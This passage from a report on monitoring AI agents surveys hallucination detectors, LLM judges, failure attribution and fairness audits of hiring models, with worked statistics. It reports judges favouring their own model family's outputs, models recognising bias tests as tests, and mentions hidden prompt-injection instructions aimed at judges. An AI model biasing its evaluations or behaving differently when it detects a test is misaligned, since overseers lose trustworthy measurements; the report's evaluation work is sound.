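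Results elsewhere are better but still modest. *BEACON* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for methods modelled on SelfCheckGPT. Ridder and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.74 for semantic entropy on four datasets. *BEACON*'s own detector combined 31 signals, including semantic entropy, and reached 0.82 in its best run. Semantic entropy may still be useful as one signal among several, especially where there is no source text.

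The judge's weak results in *HalluScan* are little evidence about judges in general, because Cherif ran all the language models on one modest graphics card and the judge was evidently small too. More usefully, Cherif tested whether a threshold tuned on one of the three sets worked on another. The share of wrong answers ranged from 2.5% to 93% across the sets.

| Test questions | Wrong answers | Average F1 with a threshold from another set | F1 from flagging every answer |
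|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 93% | 0.85 (tuned on Natural Questions) | 0.96 |
| Natural Questions, from Google searches | 74% | 0.82 (tuned on TruthfulQA) | 0.85 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 2.5% | 0.06 (tuned on TruthfulQA) | 0.05 |

The borrowed thresholds' F1 of 0.85 is weak evidence of successful transfer, because flagging every answer would have scored higher. On the school science questions, where errors were rare, the thresholds were almost useless, and most live agents are closer to that case. Cherif also reports an AUROC of 0.93 for sampling agreement on those questions, but only five of the 200 answers were wrong, so a few different answers could have changed that figure a lot.

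### Detectors trained for the job

Trained detectors have produced better results, and the main doubt is whether they work on data unlike their training data. Ridder and colleagues built RAGognize, a training set of 18,492 labelled answers, from Wikipedia facts dated after May 2024, which the four models they used could not have learned in training. For half of the questions, they left out the passage with the answer, so a model had to either decline to answer or make something up.

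The detector, RAGognizer, trains the probe and the language model together, so the model learns both to answer questions and to separate supported from unsupported text in its internal states. This training also reduced the hallucination rate, from 57% to 13% for Llama 2 7B and from 5.6% to 3.6% for the newer Qwen3-4B. The table gives AUROC for whole answers, and "own" marks a detector's results on the test portion of a dataset it trained on.

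| Detector | RAGTruth | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 0.87 | 0.95 (own) | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| HallucinationProbes | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.92 (own) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

LettuceDetect, which reads text without access to internal states, scores 0.92 on RAGTruth but transfers badly to almost every other set. RAGognizer transfers much better, but its lead over the other detectors comes largely from its own set. It averages 0.835 on the other three sets, compared with 0.831 for HallucinationProbes, an earlier method that was trained on none of the four. These results are good evidence for probes in general, but only weak evidence that joint training makes a better detector.

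Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, works like a judge but returns a probability for each question instead of a written verdict. It can answer many questions about one text in a single call. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 44 benchmarks covering ten kinds of failure, from sycophancy to privacy violations. With one general question per benchmark and no examples, Jev reached a median AUROC of 0.886 across the 31 benchmarks where this was possible. Only six of the 44 benchmarks concern hallucination, so the median doesn't measure how well Jev detects it.

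Jev's rankings carried over to new data better than its thresholds did. Its average probability on a benchmark typically differed from the true share of failures by about 12 percentage points. Setting the threshold with ten labelled examples raised the median F1 from 0.71 to 0.79, but the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels. On benchmarks with validated labels, it made the result slightly worse.

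A shop could still make good use of the probabilities by acting on the clear cases and sending the rest to a person. When Guo and colleagues kept only the half of Jev's decisions with probabilities furthest from 50%, median accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. Jev's low price may matter as much as its accuracy, because the shop could check every reply instead of a sample. One pass over 19 benchmarks cost $0.30 with Jev and $18.96 with the LLM judges that normally score them.

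### Who decides that an answer is wrong

All these figures depend on the labels being correct, and people find the labelling hard. Even after two rounds of training, a single TRIVIA+ annotator was right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each item and took the majority. If a company has only one employee label each reply, those labels may be wrong almost as often as the detector they are used to test.

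Labeling with a language model can be worse, because the model may make the same mistakes as the detector. Chen and colleagues scored the same detectors against human labels and against labels from a commercial language model. The judge given three worked examples had an F1 of 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against the model's. A vendor that tested its judge against a model's labels could report the higher score without intending to mislead.

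Some of the better results are less certain because LLMs labelled the test data, and detectors may share their mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the RAGognize set, and its labels had an F1 of 95% against one person's judgement of 100 answers, which is a small check. Jev had a median AUROC of 0.95 on benchmarks with unvalidated labels, most of them from LLM judges, and 0.87 on those with validated labels. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so shared mistakes may explain only part of the gap.

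### Actions and tool results

Nearly all of these tests score a piece of text, so they don't cover wrong actions that come with a truthful reply. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the shop's problem. It uses 693 complete runs from seven agent frameworks. The runs average 7.6 steps, each consisting of a thought, an action and its result. Language models had to decide whether the final answer was wrong and, if so, which step was responsible.

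Liu and colleagues define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right. In the refund run, that is the call in which the model misread the policy. The later payment call caused the harm, but correcting the misreading would have corrected the payment too.

Even judging whether a run was wrong was difficult. GPT-5 judged 71% of runs correctly, while calling every run wrong would have scored 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at finding the responsible step, with 41% accuracy compared with 9% for random guessing. The step was harder to find in longer runs, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40% on runs of up to five steps to 24% on runs of 11 or more.

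Mistakes in using tools, such as leaving out a necessary call, calling the wrong tool or giving a tool the wrong arguments, were by far the hardest to locate. Five leading commercial models located 11.6% of them on average, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, located 19.4%. Random guessing would have located 7%. A missing call may be especially hard to place because no step contains it. An outside rule, such as requiring a policy lookup before each payment, would catch some of these errors more reliably than a model that reads the trace.

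The benchmark probably makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary runs. Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully agreed, as well as runs that ended in an obvious failure. The human annotators, who could see the correct answers, agreed 99% of the time on whether a run was wrong but only 78% of the time on which step was responsible. Even a perfect detector would therefore often disagree with some annotators about the responsible step.

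### Answers with no source to check

Customers also ask things the shop's documents don't cover, such as whether the headphones work with a particular phone. Ridder and colleagues tested 12 detectors on questions about popular subjects, with and without a supporting document. With a document that agreed with what the model already knew, most detectors had an AUROC above 0.93. Without a document, the best reached 0.72 and the worst 0.31. For such questions, it matters more whether the model admits it doesn't know.

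Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. In the original version, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version, released in October 2026, has 3,000 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

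hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the number of questions a model answers wrongly divided by the number it fails to answer correctly, rather than by the total number of answers it gives. A hallucination here is a false answer, whether or not a source supports it.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Reported |
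|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | October 2026 |

The first figure comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), and the others come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026). Rates also vary with settings, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is only 4% at medium effort.

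A model can have a high hallucination rate and still give few wrong answers overall. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy on the benchmark, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The description of the net score suggests that it is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If so, the model gets about 12% of all questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly, so its hallucination rate must be high. The very small LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions it can't answer. The best choice for a shop depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

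The rates can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. These rates don't predict how often a model will misread a refund policy it has been given, because the benchmark tests what models know, not how well they use a document.

### Older models, more errors

Almost none of the detector tests use answers from models like these. The answers in RAGTruth come from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and other early models, and those in TRIVIA+ come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Cherif and Guo and colleagues tested answers from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the runs in *AgentHallu* come mainly from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Many of the detectors are old as well. A current model would probably be a better judge than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results may understate how well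 judges can perform.

But a detector's flags also become less reliable as agents improve, because errors become rarer. On the same questions, the untrained Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 57% of its answers and Qwen3-4B in 5.6%. If a detector had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, 91% of its flags would be correct on the older model's answers, but only 32% on the newer model's. This assumes that the newer model's errors are just as easy to spot. If they are also subtler, as Sinha expects, fewer than 32% of the flags would be correct.

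## Tests of language models as judges of agents

Judging an agent is a broader task than comparing one claim with one document, because the LLM judge must decide whether the agent acted correctly as well as whether it wrote something true. The evidence may be in a policy, a payment record or a tool call many steps before the reply.

### How to build a judge

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, represent the usual kind of judge as a function:

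verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is the output under evaluation, such as a reply or a whole trace, and C is the rest of the material in the judge's prompt. C normally includes a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good output, and may include a correct answer or worked examples. The verdict can be a score for one output or a preference between two. A rubric for the refund agent might contain three criteria, each scored "met" or "not met":

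- The agent looked up the current policy before it decided.
- The refund method fits the number of days since delivery.
- The reply describes the policy correctly.

A judge that sees only the customer's message and the agent's reply can't properly assess any of these. It needs the trace for the first, the delivery date and the policy for the second, and the policy for the third. The judge will often return a verdict anyway, unless its prompt allows it to answer "cannot tell".

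### Agreement with people

Teams usually validate a judge by having people label some of the same outputs and counting how often the judge agrees with them. That count misleads when one label is much more common than the other. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, includes a judge that decides whether a simulated user behaved properly. A person labelled the same 100 runs as the judge.

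| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 73 | 17 |
| Person: fail | 6 | 4 |

They agreed on 77 runs, fewer than the 90 they would have agreed on if the judge had passed every run. The judge caught only four of the ten bad runs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

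The person passed 90% of the runs and the judge 79%. They agreed on 77% of runs, but would have agreed on 73.2% (0.90 × 0.79 + 0.10 × 0.21) even if their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is (0.77 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732) = 0.14, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The labels in *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) were also lopsided, with people marking 43 of 50 answers incorrect. A judge in that paper agreed with them on 48 answers and found six of the seven correct ones, so its kappa was 0.83.

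Kappa also depends on the base rate, so it is hard to compare across datasets. A judge with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% has a kappa of 0.70 if half the outputs are wrong, but only 0.21 if 2% are wrong.

Judges seem to agree best with people when the rubric spells out what a correct output contains. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge received grading notes for each subgoal, and its kappa with a human rater was between 0.84 and 0.92. *ClawTrack* (2026) gave a judge and three experts the same task-specific rubrics for 50 turns of agents' work. The judge's kappa with the experts was 0.85, compared with 0.87 among the experts. With the broader criteria of *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), kappa was 0.82 on one dimension and 0.64 on another.

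In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy a system, and 0.67 for exploratory work. Alpha is related to kappa but also handles changing raters and missing labels. Caban acknowledges that some of the proposed limits are conventions, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.81 should not be given much weight.

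### Changing the wording, layout and content

A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge would give the same verdict if the agent had phrased its reply differently. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a tool for testing this. The tool uses a language model to alter outputs whose correct labels are known, then counts how often a judge gives the expected verdict. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on ten items from each of three benchmarks. The judges mostly gave yes-or-no verdicts on FORTRESS and HarmBench, which concern harmful content, and scored student essays from 1 to 6 on PERSUADE.

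| Expected verdicts, average of four judges | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text, judged repeatedly | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Spacing or indentation changed (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrased | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Made longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | 50% | 63% | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout reduced the judges' accuracy more than paraphrasing did. Comparison with the scores on unaltered text supports this only for HarmBench. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced accuracy much more, and on PERSUADE the judges were already so inaccurate that layout made little difference. Each test had only ten items, so a single item changes a judge's score by ten points, and most of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

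The last row is more worrying for a shop. On FORTRESS, when the content changed enough to reverse the correct answer, the judges gave the new answer only half the time.

The judges did better on 32 agent transcripts, half edited to violate a rubric and half to satisfy it. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick each judged 29 correctly. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet for this test, missed five of the 16 violations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged four of the 16 compliant transcripts. People had to correct 14 of the 16 violating transcripts by hand before the test.

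All these judges now have newer versions, but the method is easy to reuse. The shop could copy the trace of the $129 refund, change "44 days" to "24 days" throughout, and check that the judge's verdict on the refund changes from "wrong" to "right". It could then change only the customer's spelling and check that the verdict stays the same.

### Whether errors compound

Caban's main argument concerns the whole process of evaluating an agent. Its premises are that an evaluation has three stages (writing tasks, simulating users and judging results), that each stage loses some validity, and that the losses multiply:

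V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25%, the product is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%.

There is good evidence of losses in the first two stages. Caban cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. In another study, agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. But Caban couldn't calculate V₃ for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined. Most score agents with a fixed rule, so there is no second rater, and the only one that partly uses an LLM judge has no published comparison of that judge with people. Caban therefore has no total for any real benchmark.

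The weakest premise is that the three factors can be multiplied. Suppose that of 100 test cases, 30 have a flawed task, 20 have an unrealistic customer and 25 get a wrong verdict. If the problems are independent, about 42 cases are sound. If they overlap as much as possible, 70 are sound, and if they never overlap, 25 are. The product is therefore an estimate that assumes independence, not an upper limit. Caban does call it a heuristic, not a theorem, and warns that models from one provider may share biases at every stage. It is also unclear what the product would mean, because the three factors measure different things and an agreement coefficient is not a share of sound cases.

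The problem is simpler in live monitoring because real customers supply the requests, so only the judge's errors remain. A shop that tests its agent on simulated customers before release faces all three sources of error.

Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. A broader claim that about 80% used such statistics wrongly or not at all is less certain, because the four raters' figures ranged from 61% to 84%. Three of those raters were language models, and 8% to 10% of the quotations they gave as evidence did not appear in the papers. If a shop's judge quotes the refund policy, ordinary code should check that the quotation appears there.

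### An audit of automatic scores

*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents*, the first version of Gurram's *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), compared automatic scores with 100 human labels. Agreement with those labels, measured by kappa, was only 0.05 for a search of the agent's answer for the expected text and 0.43 for a panel of three LLM judges. According to Caban, a single GPT-4o-mini judge did better than the panel, at 0.57, while two people agreed with each other at 0.84.

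The November 2026 version uses a validator made of fixed rules. It checks which tools the agent called, the parameters it used, the resulting state, and whether the tool results support the values in the answer. Gurram applied it to 33,583 traces from 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. On the same 306 traces, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under the text search and 5.6% under the validator.

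Gurram also planted errors by changing one argument of an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, then compared each altered run with an unaltered one. Over 1,085 pairs, the validator measured a rise in the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, or 22 percentage points. A panel of LLM judges measured a rise of only 2.5 points. If the panel's sensitivity and specificity were the same for altered and unaltered runs, they added up to only about 1.11, compared with 1.00 for random verdicts. A company that used such a panel to check whether an update had harmed its agent could easily miss a large rise in errors.

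The validator has known correct results from the simulated tools, which live monitoring often lacks. Where such results exist, it may be better than people. It disagreed with the majority of three annotators in 18 cases, and the recorded tool results supported the validator in 16 of them and the annotators in none. That is a good reason for the shop to rely on its rule against late card refunds and keep the judge for what rules can't cover.

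### Judges that favour their own outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than equally good outputs from other models. It is easy to confuse with skill, because a strong model may give its own answers high marks and deserve them. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separate the two with human scores. In simplified form, their model is:

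judge's score = a + b × human score + c × (1 if the output is the judge's own, otherwise 0)

The self-preference is c. In the paper's example, a is zero, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25, so a judge gives an answer that people score at 0.50 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the answer itself and 0.40 if another model did. The full statistical model also allows for differences between judges and for favouritism towards models from the same company.

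The team collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three people rate each one on up to six qualities, and used the same nine models as judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own families. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But 0.02 was about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the bias could change which of them ranked first.

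Part of what earlier studies called self-preference is probably uncertainty. On hard questions, a judge tends to produce wrong answers and may also choose between answers almost at random, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer without favouring it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to this uncertainty. Some self-preference remains, however. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges wrongly favoured their own answers mainly on tasks they did badly themselves, and that reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which is closer to the shop's business, all four judges favoured customer service agents built on their own model family, though GPT-5 did so least.

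A constant bias matters little when a team tracks one agent with one judge, because it raises every month's scores equally. It matters when the team compares two models or replaces the agent's model with one from the judge's family. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes a check that needs no human labels. For the same answer, it compares the rank given by the model's own judge with the average rank given by outside judges. A gap would show that the judges differ, but people would still have to determine which is right.

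### Finding the faulty step

As *AgentHallu* showed, finding the step responsible for a failure is harder than judging the whole run. For teams of agents, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) measures the share of runs in which a judge names the responsible step (step accuracy) and the share in which it names the responsible agent (agent accuracy). Naming the agent is easier. *ASCon* (2026), a small model trained for this task, averaged 82% agent accuracy and 64% step accuracy.

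Two benchmarks from 2025 established the task. Who&When contains failed runs by teams of agents, each with one step labelled as the mistake. TRAIL has 148 traces with 841 labelled errors in 21 categories, and a judge must identify each error's span and category. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest TRAIL results, along with a rerun of TRAIL's original judging method on the same recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compiles the figures for Who&When.

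| Benchmark | Original method | Best recent result | Best fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 26% | 52% | 16% (always the first step) |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 9% | 28% | 12% (always the last step) |
| TRAIL, general assistant tasks | 22% | 44% | – |
| TRAIL, software tasks | 4% | 10% | – |

On the 58 runs by hand-built teams, *DAAF* (2026) reached 25.9% and a plain prompt that goes through the trace one step at a time reached 24.1%, a difference of one run.

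The last column matters because fixed guesses can do very well on some datasets. On several sets of τ-bench failures, Naagarajan and Streif found that always blaming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most of these runs the agent had given up, and the labelling rule counted the point where it gave up as the mistake. When they replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 11%. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), by contrast, 68% of first errors are in the first step.

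A trained locator can also lose its advantage on unfamiliar agents. *RecordRoute* (2026) found the exact step in 82% of runs on tasks it had not seen in training. On agent frameworks it had not seen, it found the step in 49.0% of runs, while always naming the last step was correct in 49.4%.

Finding the approximate location of a mistake may still save an engineer time. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) came within five steps of the labelled mistake in 73% of runs. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one labelled error in 81% of the TRAIL traces they examined, so many traces have no single right answer. A successor called TELBench, from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), therefore labels every span as an error or not.

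### What 95% accuracy per step means

Suppose a judge labels each step of a 20-step trace as sound or faulty and is right on 95% of steps. If its errors are independent, it labels all 20 steps correctly in 36% of traces (0.95²⁰). To label every step correctly in 95% of traces, it would have to be right on 99.7% of steps.

A judge's errors on different steps may not be independent, so its accuracy on whole traces may be higher or lower than independence would predict. For example, a judge might misunderstand the refund policy in one trace out of ten, mislabel half the steps in that trace and make no other mistakes. It would be right on 95% of steps and label 90% of traces perfectly. But if every trace has 20 steps and exactly one is faulty, a judge that calls every step sound is also right on 95% of steps, yet it never labels a whole trace correctly or finds a fault. A buyer told that a judge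 is 95% accurate per step should therefore ask what share of the faulty steps it finds.

### Judges that gather evidence

An agentic judge can open files, query databases or run code before it decides. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the January edition of the survey by You and colleagues, presents agentic judges as the successor to the ordinary LLM judge, with tools to collect evidence and several agents to reduce bias. A comparison in the November edition is less favorable to them. It covers five agentic methods and three ordinary reasoning models on benchmarks that mostly involve choosing the better of two answers.

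| Benchmark (score out of 100) | Best agentic method | Other agentic methods | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1 | 52.0–87.6 | 86.0 |
| RM-Bench | 83.7 | 50.2–66.9 | 73.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.7 | 44.8–51.9 | 67.7 |

One method, TIR-Judge, accounts for nearly all the gains. The methods also run on different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gathering evidence. The benchmarks supply fixed pairs of answers and contain no payment record for a judge to look up, so they measure this skill only partly, as You and colleagues point out.

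Sanayei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tested judges where such records exist. Their own judge, SAURON, searches the trace and the final state of the system. For the refund, it might claim that delivery was 44 days before the request and point to the order record. A separate check then compares the claim with the record, and SAURON can base its verdict only on claims that pass. They tested SAURON and several other judges on 100 personal-assistant runs with 2,586 human-labelled criteria, then on 637 pairs of runs in which only one run had a planted fault.

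| Judge, all using GPT-5.6 Sol | Evidence it can inspect | F1 for unmet criteria | Planted faults caught | False alarms | Cost of the 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Trace and final state | 0.96 | 97% | 2% | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 52% | 43% | $388 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge (an earlier tool) | Trace and final state | 0.52 | 78% | 42% | $235 |
| Autorubric | Agent's reply | 0.65 | 51% | 68% | $76 |

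A judge that marked every criterion unmet would score about 0.46, so access to evidence is not enough by itself, though it helps a good deal. Given the full trace, Autorubric caught 84% of the planted faults with 13% false alarms. Removing the trace lowered SAURON's F1 by 0.15. Removing the separate check on claims, which accounted for 40% of SAURON's cost, lowered it by only 0.03.

Sanayei and colleagues tested their own product on their company's data, and all the runs came from one agent, so other buyers may see worse results. If the rates held for refunds and the error rate were 2%, half of SAURON's flags would be right, compared with 12% of the flags from Autorubric with the trace. Tools also create new risks. A customer's message could contain hidden instructions to the judge, so it is unwise to give a judge permission to change anything.

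### Panels and human labels

A panel of judges, like a second detector, helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time if they all make the same errors.

The evidence so far is closer to the second case. The best panel of three that Dev and colleagues tried on agent transcripts was exactly as accurate as the best single judge, and Gurram's first panel was worse than one of the cheaper judges. *TRAJDEBUG* asked one model 40 times for the faulty step and took the most common answer, which was right in 30% of runs, so the wrong answers must often have agreed. Caban, like Spiliopoulou and colleagues, recommends mixing model families, which should reduce self-preference but can't remove a misunderstanding that all the families share.

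The evidence for using human labels is stronger, partly because they expose unclear rubrics. Sanayei and colleagues read all 65 cases in which SAURON disagreed with people, and in 62 of them the disagreement was about what the criterion meant. When Naagarajan and Streif told a judge to count the point where an agent gives up as the mistake, the judge's step accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another. The shop's reviewers should therefore label some refunds, discuss each case where the judge disagrees with them, rewrite the rubric and test it on new refunds. The shop can also use the labels to correct its overall error rate for the judge's mistakes.

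### Judging everything or a sample

A shop with 5,000 refund requests a day handles about 150,000 a month. The October 2026 fault test gives recent costs per run for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the test's personal-assistant runs were much longer than a typical refund run.

| Method | Cost per run | All 150,000 | Random 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the reply | $0.02 | $3,000 | $6 |
| Judge reads the full trace | $0.26 | $39,000 | $78 |
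| SAURON | $0.21 | $31,500 | $63 |
| Employee, two minutes each | – | 5,000 hours | 10 hours |

Short traces cost far less to judge. At the prices Dev and colleagues list, a judge that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200 would cost 1.5 cents per refund with Claude Opus 4.5 and less than a tenth of a cent with Llama 4 Maverick. Judging every refund would then cost about $2,250 a month with Opus or $100 a month with Maverick.

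Employees can estimate the error rate from the random 300, so the only reason to judge every refund is to catch individual mistakes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common mistakes are. At an error rate of 2%, SAURON would cost about $11 and take four minutes of staff time for each wrong refund it found, which is worthwhile if each one loses the shop $129. At one error in 1,000, it would cost about $216 and take 43 minutes for each one, and the shop would do better to judge only its largest refunds.

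## Tests for bias in outputs

Someone who has the policy can spot the refund agent's false claim in a single reply, but unequal treatment usually shows only across many replies. An agent that rejects a qualified job applicant may have made a random mistake, applied a bad rule to everyone, or responded to her name, and the agent's trace could look the same in all three cases. To tell these cases apart, the shop has to compare many applicants from different groups, but its logs seldom record each applicant's group.

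### Four measures on one example

Suppose the shop uses an agent to screen applications for warehouse jobs, and 600 people apply. The shop knows each applicant's group, and its managers later review every application to see who was qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Invited to an interview | 120 (30%) | 45 (22.5%) |
| Qualified applicants | 160 | 60 |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 48 (30%) | 18 (30%) |

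The simplest measure is the difference in selection rates, here 7.5 percentage points. Auditors often divide the rates instead, which gives an impact ratio of 22.5% / 30% = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US convention, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Chance could still explain this gap, because with so few applicants the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.56 to 1.01.

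An error-rate test compares people who should have received the same decision. The agent rejected 30% of the qualified applicants in both groups, so by this measure it treated them equally. The selection rates differ mainly because 40% of the applicants in group A were qualified, compared with 30% in group B. Selection rates can also match when error rates differ. If the agent had invited 60 people from group B, the impact ratio would be 1.00, but the agent could still have rejected half of that group's qualified applicants. Error rates are harder to obtain than selection rates because an employer seldom learns how well the people it rejected would have done. Even with perfect labels of who was qualified, the agent usually can't satisfy every fairness measure at once, as Chouldechova's equation shows.

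A paired test changes one detail of an application, such as the name, and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose the shop submits all 600 applications to a test copy of the agent twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The decision differs in 30 pairs, of which 18 favour the group A name and 12 the group B name. The flip rate is 5% (30 of 600), but the net gap is only one percentage point (6 of 600). McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean to one side by more than chance would explain, where b and c are the two counts:

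χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

The result is 0.83, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The shop has no good evidence that the agent prefers either group, although either the name or randomness in the model changed the outcome for one application in 20. The shop could test for dialect bias by rewriting the cover letters, but it is hard to change a letter's dialect without also changing its tone or clarity.

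Political slant is a systematic difference in how an agent treats political viewpoints. To test the hiring agent for it, the shop could make two copies of each application, one listing volunteer work for a left-wing party and the other listing the same work for a right-wing party. For a chatbot, testers send matched requests from opposite sides of an issue and compare the answers.

### Paired applications in hiring

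Economists have run paired tests on human employers for decades. In one recent experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies, and distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which companies contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real job postings and answered only "yes" or "no".

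GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training caused it. But their older generation consists of a single model, and they didn't test the cause.

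The net gap can hide how often a name changes a model's decision. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points, but its decision differed in 15% of pairs. The models ran at a setting meant to remove randomness, so the names probably caused most of those differences. Many of the differences cancelled out in the average, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of her name.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less evidence of bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applications, loans and medical triage. In each area they combined 12 profiles with 40 names, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap in hiring decisions was 0.2 points, with a confidence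 interval that included zero.

A null result is only useful if the test could have found a bias. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their analysis measured an added difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the smaller estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their results are good evidence that there are no large biases, but weaker evidence that there are no small ones, particularly in lending and triage.

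The design of the test also affected the answers. When the models ranked four identical applications with different names, they tied them every time. They also did so when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence about race specifically. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described the name comparison as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran got informative rankings only when they disguised the test by giving the candidates different qualifications, balanced across names. In those rankings, the candidate listed first gained about 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any they measured for race. Employers that use a model to rank applicants should therefore shuffle the order. *Small Changes, Big Impact* guards against the same problem in its test of 18 models by running each comparison twice, with the positions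 swapped.

### What simple tests leave out

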